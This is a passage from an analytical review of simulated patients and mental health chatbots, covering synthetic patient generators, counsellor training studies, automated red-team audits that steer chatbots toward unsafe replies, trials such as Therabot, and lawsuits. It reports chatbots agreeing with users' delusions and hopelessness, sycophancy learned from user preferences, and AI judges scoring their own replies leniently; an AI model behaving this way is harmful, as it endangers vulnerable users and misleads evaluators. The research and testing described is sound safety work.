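| Medical history | 100.0 | 99.6 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Disease timeline | 82.3 | 81.0 | 77.2 | 69.5 |
| Psychological scales | 67.7 | 71.3 | 53.3 | 49.3 |
| Role-play profile | 60.7 | 57.0 | 50.3 | 48.7 |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were practically tied, and both were clearly ahead of the other two. A timeline score of 82.3 means that GPT-4o deducted about 18 points for faults it detected, not that 82% of the dates were realistic. A tidy, complete timeline could lose very few points even if it didn't resemble any real illness.

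The marks were also lower for the parts most specific to psychiatry. All four models scored at least 9.7 points lower on psychological scales and on the role-play profile, which covers how the patient talks and copes, than on the timeline. Aghaee and colleagues did not report results for one model with a single prompt, so it's unclear from these marks what the five agents add.

They also measured variety by converting each profile into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the profiles' average distance from the centre of the group. Claude's patients were the most varied, at 0.353, while GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's both scored 0.275. Without the same measurement for real patients, nobody can tell whether 0.353 is realistic.

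### One patient's timeline

GPT-5 generated the patient that Aghaee and colleagues present in detail, a 51-year-old respiratory therapist from North Carolina. His profile lists his age at each diagnosis, and a separate timeline shows how long ago events happened, so readers can compare the two.

| Condition | Age in the profile | Timeline entry | Age by the timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 46 | 5 years ago | 46 |
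| High blood fats | 47 | 4 years ago | 47 |
| Acid reflux | 48 | 3 years ago | 48 |
| Sleep apnoea | 50 | 12 months ago | 50 |

All four agree, and the medication also fits, with five years on a blood pressure tablet and three years on a drug for reflux. Language models often lose track of dates, so this consistency is an achievement for generated text. But it shows only that two parts of one profile match.

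The same dates look less natural compared with how illness usually develops. The profile also gives him arthritis of the knee at 49, so he acquires exactly one of these conditions each year from 46 to 50. A single check-up could easily have found both the high blood pressure and the abnormal blood fats. As with the tidied version of Nadia's scores, this pattern would matter only if many patients showed it.

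One timeline entry conflicts with ordinary prescribing. It says he started semaglutide, a weekly injection for weight loss, four months ago and was taking 1.7 mg within about a month. The standard US schedule starts at 0.25 mg and increases every four weeks, to 0.5 mg, 1 mg and then 1.7 mg, so patients normally reach 1.7 mg after twelve weeks. A doctor may depart from this schedule, and nothing else in the profile contradicts the entry, so a check for internal consistency would give no reason to flag it. GPT-4o gave this patient an overall score of 81, one point below the highest in the study.

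He is also an odd choice to represent obesity with mental illness, because his psychiatric conditions, insomnia and ADHD, are not among the four that SynthAgent set out to model. The published timeline follows his weight, blood pressure and reflux but contains no repeated scores for mood, sleep or attention, so it cannot be compared with the course of a psychiatric illness.

### The comparison still to be made

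Aghaee and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated internal quality and variety, not external clinical validity, and they recommend involving clinicians in future work. SynthAgent therefore has the same gap they identified in earlier simulators. It produces data over time, but nobody has shown that the data follow the course of real illnesses.

The team already has much of the data it would need to test the simulated records, because almost all of the 70,000 claims histories played no direct part in generating the patients. Researchers could compare those histories with the simulated records on the order of diagnoses, the time between them, and how long people keep refilling a prescription. They could also train a prediction program on the simulated records and test it on the real ones.

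Thirty patients per model would be far too few. If 40% of real patients stop a drug within six months, a simulator that matched this rate would produce between 7 and 17 such patients in most groups of 30. A simulator with a true rate of 30% or 50% would usually fall within that range too, so the comparison would need hundreds or thousands of simulated patients.

Insurance claims can show when a doctor diagnosed depression and when the patient last collected the tablets, but not whether the patient felt better. To test whether simulated patients' symptoms change realistically, researchers would need real patients with both dated treatment records and repeated questionnaire scores. They would then have to check that simulated scores change in the same way as real ones after treatment starts, stops or lapses.

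## Simulated patients as trainers and test users without clinical checks

An unrealistic simulated patient causes harm only after a counsellor has learned from it, a developer has trained a chatbot on its conversations, or a company has concluded from its reactions that a chatbot is safe for people who are ill.

### Practice that made counsellors less empathetic

If every simulated patient a trainee practises with opens up at once and feels better by the fourth message, the trainee may come to expect this of real clients and push for solutions when they don't improve. Hoang and colleagues warn that unrealistic patients could reinforce such misconceptions. The simulated patients in the closest experiment had a different fault. They resisted advice but hardly reacted to empathy.

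Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) recruited 94 people with less than a year of counselling experience for *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*. Each person chatted by text with one simulated patient for 10 minutes, practised on a second for 20 minutes, and then chatted with a third for 10 minutes. During the practice, a language model commented on the messages of one randomly chosen group and suggested better wording. The other group practised without comments.

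A separate program then labelled every message in the first and last chats by type. The table shows the change in each type's share of messages, in percentage points.

| Kind of message | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Strong reflections of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

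The group that practised alone made fewer poor suggestions but became significantly less empathetic. Its confidence in its listening and questioning also rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The group that received feedback improved significantly in its reflections and questions, but its gain in empathy could be due to chance.

Louie and colleagues think the trainees adapted to what the patients rewarded. The patients were instructed to doubt suggestions, so trainees who gave hasty advice met resistance and gave less of it. But the patients responded in much the same way whether or not a message was empathetic, so trainees had no reason to keep trying to be empathetic. This fits with Gong and colleagues' measurements, which showed a weak link between counsellors' moves and simulated patients' reactions. Testing the explanation would require a third group that practised on a more responsive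 patient.

Empathy may also have fallen because the last chat was with a different patient from the first, or because participants were tired by then. Neither reason explains the 15-point difference in empathy between the groups, because both groups met the same patients. But the feedback group had an advantage, because the researchers trained the scoring program on the same annotated conversations that the feedback model had learned from. The study also ended within 75 minutes, so it can't show whether either group later treated real clients differently.

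Experienced counsellors had written these patients, other counsellors had rated them ready for training, and at least 88 of the 94 participants found each one authentic, but nobody had checked whether the patients reacted differently to good and bad counselling. After the last chat, 48% of the people who practised alone said they had used suggestions well, compared with 14% of those who had feedback. Some had repeatedly reworded the same solution to persuade the patient.

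### Relief that teaches a chatbot nothing

Developers also use simulated counselling conversations to train chatbots. A chatbot can learn from them, for example, how to sound warm, ask open questions and end a session. Gong and colleagues note that synthetic data can match or beat human data on the usual measures, including helping skills and the performance of counsellor models trained on the data. But it is much harder to learn from such data which reply would help a particular client.

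In the simplest kind of training, a model learns to predict the counsellor's next line from the conversation so far. No step checks whether that line helped the client. The model learns to imitate the counsellors in its data, but some situations rarely appear there. According to *CounselTraj* (2026), clients in synthetic datasets describe their problems in too much detail, cooperate too readily and rarely give short replies. The conversations are also much shorter than one-hour online sessions between people, which average 36 to 38 turns. A model trained on these datasets would have few examples of how to respond to a client who keeps giving short, noncommittal answers.

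Even data from human sessions can contain this fault. In PsyDial-D4, one of the two collections of one-hour sessions, a language model generated the clients' lines to protect their privacy. The length of those lines changes over a session much as it does in synthetic data.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and receives a reward for the better ones, could in principle teach it what helps. If the reward is the client's improvement, the model learns from a difference:

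learning signal for a reply = improvement after that reply − average improvement after all the replies tried

A model might try both listening to Nadia and lecturing her at the same point in a conversation. If her mood rises by 3 points after listening and 1 after the lecture, the average is 2 and the signals are +1 and −1, so the model will listen more. If her mood rises by 2 points either way, because she is instructed to feel better by then, both signals are zero. Rewarding the model for the client's mood at the end of the conversation could even teach it to keep Nadia talking until her scheduled recovery.

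Testing the chatbot on simulated clients like those it trained on would hide the problem. Hoang and colleagues point out that cooperative simulated patients raise the scores of the counsellor models they talk to, and in Gou's study the simulated students' mood improved with all eight counsellors. Wang and colleagues, who compared filmed therapy with synthetic sessions, recommend training on real counselling, in which therapists adjust their tone and intensity to the client's signals. None of this research has studied how a chatbot trained on unresponsive clients affects real users, so the harm to them is an inference, though a reasonable one.

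### Fifteen simulated drinkers

Simulated patients are most tempting as test users, because nobody wants to test a chatbot's safety on a suicidal person. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues describe an automated form of red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Their test covers four weekly sessions of treatment for alcohol use disorder.

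They created 15 patients by combining five types of alcohol dependence from a US survey with three stages of readiness to change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays each patient and goes through five steps before every reply:

1. It interprets the therapist's message in light of the patient's beliefs. A patient who feels beyond help might hear advice to stop drinking as an impossible demand.
2. It updates ten ratings from 1 to 5, such as hopelessness, craving and belief in being able to cope.
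3. It writes down why they changed.
4. It picks a way of handling the emotion, such as changing the subject.
5. It writes the reply.

After each session, the model writes a diary of the patient's following week and decides which of ten kinds of harm occurred, from neglected duties and relapse to suicide.

To validate the patients, the researchers had them fill in standard questionnaires. Hopelessness scores closely matched the intended levels (rank correlation 0.97), but the model had those levels in its prompt. Nine people with knowledge of addiction treatment read 30 sessions and rated their realism at 3.77 out of 5. One said a patient talked "like a dramatic Disney movie". The raters praised the diaries most.

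Six "therapists" each had 30 courses of treatment with these patients. Two used motivational interviewing (MI), a method that helps people find their own reasons to change. One was a deliberately abusive chatbot, and all 30 of its patients quit after the first session, so the simulation can at least tell abuse from care. The results for the other five were:

| Therapist | Harmful events | Suicides |
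|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with minimal instructions | 217 | 3 |
| Gemini with MI instructions | 262 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 |
| ChatGPT with MI instructions | 362 | 1 |
| Official self-help booklet | 489 | 4 |

The booklet, from the US alcohol research institute, did worse than every chatbot. For this test, the researchers had to change the patients' instructions so that they read passages and produced thoughts instead of replies. Reading the booklet may be worse for people than talking to a chatbot, or the simulation may simply make patients decline when nobody responds to them. Only a comparison with human readers could settle this.

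The totals are also far too high to be forecasts. With the best-scoring chatbot, the average patient suffered seven harmful events in at most four weeks. Thirteen of the 150 courses in the table, nearly 9%, ended in suicide, which would be catastrophic in a real clinic. So many patients died or dropped out that only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place. Steenstra and colleagues calculated that 23 courses per therapist were enough to make every measure stable. More runs of the same simulation would therefore give similar numbers, but those numbers could still be wrong for real patients.

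The transcripts are more useful. In one session with Character.AI's "Psychologist", the patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, and the chatbot debated how to get out of the mine instead of asking about the person. It then agreed with the patient's increasingly hopeless comparisons and finally predicted that the patient would "break again". The simulated patient died by suicide after the session. The researchers counted 13 severe breakdowns among this chatbot's patients and 2 among those of Gemini with MI instructions.

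Steenstra and colleagues argue that once a chatbot has behaved like this, it hardly matters whether the patient was realistic, because the chatbot has shown what it can do. They are right about its capacity for harm, which is a good reason to fix the chatbot or keep it from the public. But the patient's realism still matters for estimating how often people would encounter the behaviour. One evaluator noticed that some sessions turned into a "metaphor argument" between two AIs stuck in a loop, and a person might have stopped answering long before the worst replies.

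### An audit designed to provoke failures

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues ran a larger test of general chatbots. They looked for replies that would comfort most people but reinforce a particular person's illness. For example, a chatbot may agree that a coincidence is meaningful when the user is prone to psychosis, or become the only confidant of someone who fears being abandoned.

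Three psychiatrists wrote the simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting approval for a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character and steer the chatbot toward an unsafe reply. It could stop once it had succeeded. In separate runs, Claude models scored the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 on concerning behaviour and 12 related measures.

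To check the users and the scores, the researchers showed 27 doctors individual user messages, each with the chatbot's reply. The doctors rated the users' realism at 4.15 out of 5 and called only 1% of the messages clearly artificial. They did not see how a conversation developed, which is where simulated patients differ most from people. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist.

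The automatic scores correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, while two doctors' scores correlated with each other at 0.41. The program's scores therefore predicted one doctor's scores about as well as another doctor's scores did, but the doctors agreed too little to provide a firm standard. A psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of the whole conversations, and his ratings were closer to the program's (0.73 on a measure of consistency).

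Psychosis and mania drew the largest number of concerning replies, and obsessive-compulsive disorder drew the fewest. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. When the researchers rewrote a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply and let the conversation continue, its replies were safer for at least the next five turns. Simulation is best suited to tests like this, because nobody could rerun a real person's crisis from the middle with one message changed.

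Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest, averaging 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1, ahead of GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 as both user and judge, and Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.90. That is still lower than GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores come from different tests because the researchers did not retest the other chatbots this way. They also found that judges were more lenient toward their own replies.

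Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor" because 30 profiles cannot cover every way a conversation might go wrong. The term fits the variety of failures but not their frequency. At least 482 of 720 conversations (67%) with the eight chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained a reply that scored 7 or more for concern. But the simulated users were trying to provoke such replies, and people who aren't trying may get them far less often. The researchers say the simulated users are not calibrated copies of real patients.

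Other designs make it easier to tell whether a chatbot has missed something. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians wrote ten user profiles, each with a fixed level of suicide risk and a tendency to reveal more or less of it. As with PSYCHE's answer key, raters can compare the chatbot's response with the risk in the profile, as long as the simulated user conveys that risk.

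### Patients who all have a diagnosis

A test can also miss a failure because it leaves some people out. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, the October 2026 study behind the PsyCPG profiles, evaluates PsyCIDRA. In this system, one AI agent interviews a person and another proposes diagnoses for an expert to review. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues tested it with both simulated patients and real people, which few such studies do.

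The PsyCPG simulated patients had passed more checks than most. Two psychology experts interviewed 30 of them and 30 others run from the raw notes of the same cases. The experts rated the PsyCPG patients 4.50 out of 5 for quality and the others 3.83. They saw excessive disclosure in 3 of the PsyCPG interviews and 11 of the others.

PsyCIDRA's first diagnosis was correct for 60.5% of 81 new simulated patients, compared with 51.9% for the same language model with simpler instructions. Then 101 adult volunteers in Iran each talked to one of the two systems, and two psychologists read the transcripts. For 58 of the volunteers, the psychologists found too little evidence to propose any diagnosis.

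Every simulated patient came from a case with a diagnosis, so the simulation could not show how the systems would handle people who may have none. In the 58 transcripts from such people, the simpler system proposed a disorder 31 times and PsyCIDRA's diagnostic agent did so 19 times. A developer who tested only on simulated patients would have missed this tendency to overdiagnose.

Interview ratings also differed between simulated patients and people. Experts rated PsyCIDRA's interviews with simulated patients 0.25 points higher than the simpler system's on a five-point form, but only 0.08 points higher with people. With people, they rated its diagnostic questioning slightly lower than the simpler system's. They flagged a safety concern in 1 of 46 simulated interviews and 5 of 101 human ones. These numbers are too small to compare, and the researchers say they cannot tell from their group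 of volunteers how often rare harms occur.

### The same test with people

The most direct check on simulated test users comes from general medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to say what care they would need, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. Some consulted one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

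The researchers then repeated the chatbot part with GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave it the same description and questions, and instructed it to use lay language and not to invent symptoms.

| | People with a chatbot | Simulated users with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |

People did worse partly because they left things out. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never gave the rest. One participant deliberately held back a symptom to test the chatbot. The simulated user always had the full description in its prompt. People also overlooked good advice. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of people's final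 answers included one.

Simulated users also varied too little. Each of the 30 pairings of a problem and a chatbot ran ten times, and in 26 pairings the simulated users chose the right level of care either every time or never.

Bean and colleagues then asked whether problems that were easy for simulated users were also easy for people. They fitted a straight line:

people's accuracy on a problem = constant + slope × simulated users' accuracy on it

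For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that if simulated users always solved one problem and never solved another, people would solve the first only 33 percentage points more often. For naming conditions, all three slopes were close to zero or slightly negative, so the simulation did not help predict which problems people would find hard.

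The result for the level of care may be a little better than it looks. When simulated scores jump between 0% and 100%, the slope can be shallow even if the two groups' scores are correlated because both find the same problems hard. If the published margins of error are 95% intervals, they imply correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, though these are very uncertain with only ten problems per chatbot. Such correlations might help a developer choose which problems to examine first, but they don't justify using simulated accuracy to estimate people's accuracy.

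The study has clear limits as evidence about psychiatric patients because its participants weren't ill, the problems were physical, and the models date from 2024. Its simulated user also had a few lines of instructions, unlike the five-step simulated patients of Steenstra and colleagues. A more elaborate patient might better predict how people behave, but neither the alcohol study nor the 810-conversation audit tested this by running its scenarios with human users.

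Newer models don't seem to solve the problem by themselves. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people using an AI agent to complete tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models were not reliably more faithful. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users can also make a system look worse than it is. They underestimated a retail customer service agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a test could miss failures that mainly affect them.

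### Finding a failure and counting failures

Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test medical chatbots with people before releasing them to the public. Simulation is useful when testing with people would be unethical. A researcher can't ask someone in a manic episode to seek a chatbot's approval for a ruinous investment, but can run that conversation a hundred times with a simulated user, changing one sentence each time. If the chatbot approves the investment even once, the developer has found a real fault.

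Estimating how often such faults occur takes two further numbers for every kind of user:

failure rate in real use = sum over kinds of user of (share of conversations × chance of failure)

Suppose a chatbot fails in 60% of conversations with people in a manic episode and 2% of all others. A test with equal numbers of both would show a failure rate of 31%. If only one real conversation in a thousand involves mania, the true rate is about 2.1%. A test with simulated users can't establish the true rate on its own, because researchers choose the share of manic users when they design it. The failure rate it measures for each group may also differ from the rate for real users, since simulated users may push harder or give up sooner.

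A clean result is weaker evidence than a failure. Each chatbot in the *Nature Medicine* audit had 90 conversations. A chatbot with no serious faults in that many conversations could still have a true failure rate of about 3% with the same simulated users. The rate could be higher with real users, who may do things that no profile includes.

Real conversations are a better basis for counting failures, although the rate still depends on the denominator. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs four of the paper's six authors. A language model flagged 800 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate warning system had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 3 of those 80, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent,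 Ash had not offered crisis contacts.

Those three failures are 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of the flagged ones, or 3.75% of the confirmed cases that the warning system had missed. The last figure is the best measure of how well Ash works as a backup to the warning system. All three percentages could be too low, because clinicians never saw conversations that the language model had failed to flag. The flagging was also stricter for the second half of the sample, where three of the model's four readings had to flag a conversation instead of just one.

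Real conversations can also improve the simulated users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups users by behaviour and compares how common each group is among real and simulated users, which can reveal kinds of users missing from a test. One Ash user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours. The warning system missed the code, but the chatbot recognised it and offered crisis contacts. A researcher writing profiles would probably not have thought of such a user, but developers can now give simulated users similar codes and test every new model on them without putting anyone at risk.

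## Therapy chatbots used without a clinician

Ash's makers designed it for mental health, but far more people take their distress to general assistants. The largest first-hand estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives the share of ChatGPT's users and messages that show possible signs of serious trouble:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
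|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. Of the two suicide figures, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

By February 2026, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the October 2025 rates, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

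These numbers are rough because a detector for something so rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide. A detector that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else would flag about 1,400 people. That total would look about right, but about 500 of those people, more than a third, would not be planning suicide.

Ordinary distress is much more common. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, an October 2026 study of patients at a German outpatient clinic, cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use these chatbots for their mental health. That range mixes surveys of the general public in Germany and the UK with surveys of Americans who already used chatbots, which measure different things.

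Someone who has a therapist can still use a chatbot without clinical oversight. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

### A trial with staff on call

Therapy chatbots can help people, and the best-known evidence is a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 US adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

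After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among depressed participants given Therabot and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Heinz and colleagues report differences between the groups of 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorders. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

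At eight weeks, depression scores had improved by 7.9 points in the chatbot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group, so the estimated benefit of the chatbot is 3.7 points. Some of that benefit may come from attention and hope, since people on a waiting list know they are not being treated yet.

A trial that compares a therapy chatbot with another chatbot can partly separate these effects. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. This can test whether a purpose-built chatbot helps more than ChatGPT, which many people already have. However, this is a feasibility study, and its groups of about 60 people are large enough to look for large benefits but far too small to look for rare harms.

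Therabot's users also had staff looking after them. Among 106 people, staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot directed users in crisis to emergency help and that researchers checked the conversations. Almost 75% of its users were receiving no other treatment, so for many of them the research staff may have been the only professionals who would have noticed a problem.

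The trial therefore tested Therabot together with its staff. Without the staff, the 13 bad replies would have gone uncorrected. Nobody knows how those 28 cases would have ended, though perhaps most would have ended harmlessly. A company that released the same chatbot without staff would be offering something the trial did not test.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have a 90% chance of seeing no such case. At that rate, 1,350 of the 1.35 million people estimated above would be seriously harmed every week. Some chatbot trials also exclude people with active suicidal thoughts, which is a reasonable way to protect them but leaves out the users for whom a bad reply is most dangerous.

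*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a smaller pilot in which 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none met the criteria for contacting the participant. Participants' depression and anxiety fell by small to moderate amounts, but the pilot compared them only with their own earlier scores, and they received incentives to use the chatbot for a limited time. The pilot is good evidence that a team can quickly review alerts from a small number of users, but it provides little evidence about how users would fare if nobody reviewed the alerts.

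Reviews of the benefits have the same limitation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that the studies in such reviews typically involve clinical oversight, special safeguards or chatbots built for mental health. Reports of the worst harms mostly involve people using general-purpose assistants on their own.

### What can go wrong

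Diel and colleagues collected 119 papers on harm and identified 22 kinds, from false medical information to grief when a company shuts a chatbot down. The list comes from 32 conceptual papers that describe possible harms or discuss reported ones. It is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't show how often any of the harms occur. The review also excluded papers about benefits and did not grade the quality of the studies, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

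One of the most discussed dangers is that a chatbot will agree with a user's false beliefs. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. Suppose a man wonders whether his neighbours' porch lights are sending him messages. The chatbot replies that the pattern is striking, and he takes this as independent support. He returns with a firmer version of the belief, and the chatbot builds on it. After a few rounds, he and the chatbot seem to confirm each other's claims, although all the evidence came from him.

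This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only seven of the 119 papers focus on delusions, and six of those are theoretical. The seventh tested chatbots with simulated users whose delusions gradually escalated. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and more readily when the user hinted at them than when the user stated them openly. Like the 810-conversation audit described earlier, this test involved no real people, so it could not show whether a chatbot makes a person's delusions worse.

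Training can reduce this behaviour. On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI selected conversations that models tend to handle badly, so these figures don't measure how often replies are acceptable in everyday use. What counts as acceptable is also partly a matter of opinion, as the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

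A chatbot can also miss a risk that the user never states. According to Diel and colleagues, chatbots usually give adequate safety information when a test message mentions suicide directly, but they overestimate the seriousness of some cases and underestimate others compared with mental health professionals. Indirect signs are harder to recognize because each may look harmless alone. If a user writes on Monday that nobody would miss her, and on Thursday asks for help with a goodbye letter to her colleagues, the second message on its own looks like it comes from someone changing jobs.

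OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which connect such messages. They are short factual notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests of suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, safe replies rose by 39%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so this relative improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 42%, which would leave 58% of replies unsafe, or from 70% to 97%, which would leave 3% unsafe.

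A chatbot's reply can be stigmatising without containing dangerous advice, which makes stigma easy to overlook. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models express stigma about mental illness, and gives this as one reason not to replace therapists with them. The papers in Diel and colleagues' review attribute the problem to training data that underrepresents some groups or describes them in stigmatising ways. Some studies in the review also found that replies to certain demographic groups were less empathetic. A person who gets a wary answer after mentioning schizophrenia may not mention it again, to the chatbot or to anyone else, although none of these studies measured that.

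Research on dependence involves more real users, but most of it cannot separate cause from effect. Of the 36 papers on the subject, 19 measured dependence and mental health at a single point in time. They typically found that people more dependent on chatbots were also lonelier, more anxious or more depressed. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. In a randomized trial with 981 people, outcomes did not differ significantly by the type of chatbot use the researchers assigned, but they were worse among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

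Both results fit better with unhappy people turning to chatbots than with chatbots making people unhappy, though they don't rule out a harmful cycle in some users. Another study used a questionnaire to classify 76% of 1,000 users as lightly or moderately dependent. Nobody has checked questionnaires like this one against clinical assessments, and such a high percentage may mean that it counts ordinary habits as dependence.

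Losing access to a chatbot can also hurt users. When a company closed Soulmate, a companion chatbot, researchers interviewed 58 users, who compared the loss to a death. Some tried to recreate their companion in another chatbot. A clinician who leaves a practice normally prepares patients and refers them to someone else, but a company can close a service without doing either.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. Most safety tests start a new chat, but a distressed user may have been writing for hours. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its newest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty, but didn't specify whether this applies to each reply or to a whole conversation. If each reply is 95% reliable and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 risky moments has a 64% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰). By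 May 2026, an update had improved safe replies to suicide and self-harm in long conversations by 50%, but OpenAI again didn't publish the starting rate.

Human reviewers are a weak backup at this scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to read. OpenAI also sends safety notifications to parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's, but Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported in October that these safeguards had failed to alert parents.

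### Reported cases and lawsuits

The most serious evidence about individuals comes from news reports and courts, and much of it is allegation. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 lawsuit in which a Californian with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A Canadian mother made a similar claim in June about her daughter's suicide, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

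Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states coordinated their suits, use the same lawyers and repeat long passages word for word. The suits matter politically, but they did not come from eight independent investigations.

Courts have decided very little about whether chatbots cause harm. The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, claims in a lawsuit that a Character.AI chatbot emotionally manipulated him and encouraged him to kill himself. Crisis Now reports that the judge rejected the defendants' argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's messages. The ruling came at an early stage and did not decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

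In early 2026, a court combined a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding in California. OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because, it says, the first filings often leave out many of the circumstances. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is correct. Even when a transcript proves that a chatbot wrote something dangerous, proving that the person would otherwise have lived usually requires evidence about their illness, treatment, relationships and earlier attempts.

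A rate cannot be calculated from reported cases either. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles that covered 36 cases, so some cases appeared in more than one article. Journalists also hear mainly about deaths where someone found the chat afterwards. Among 900 million weekly users, some people will die by suicide whether or not a chatbot contributes, and others may be alive because a reply persuaded them to call someone, but both groups are hard to count.

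### Advice after a crisis

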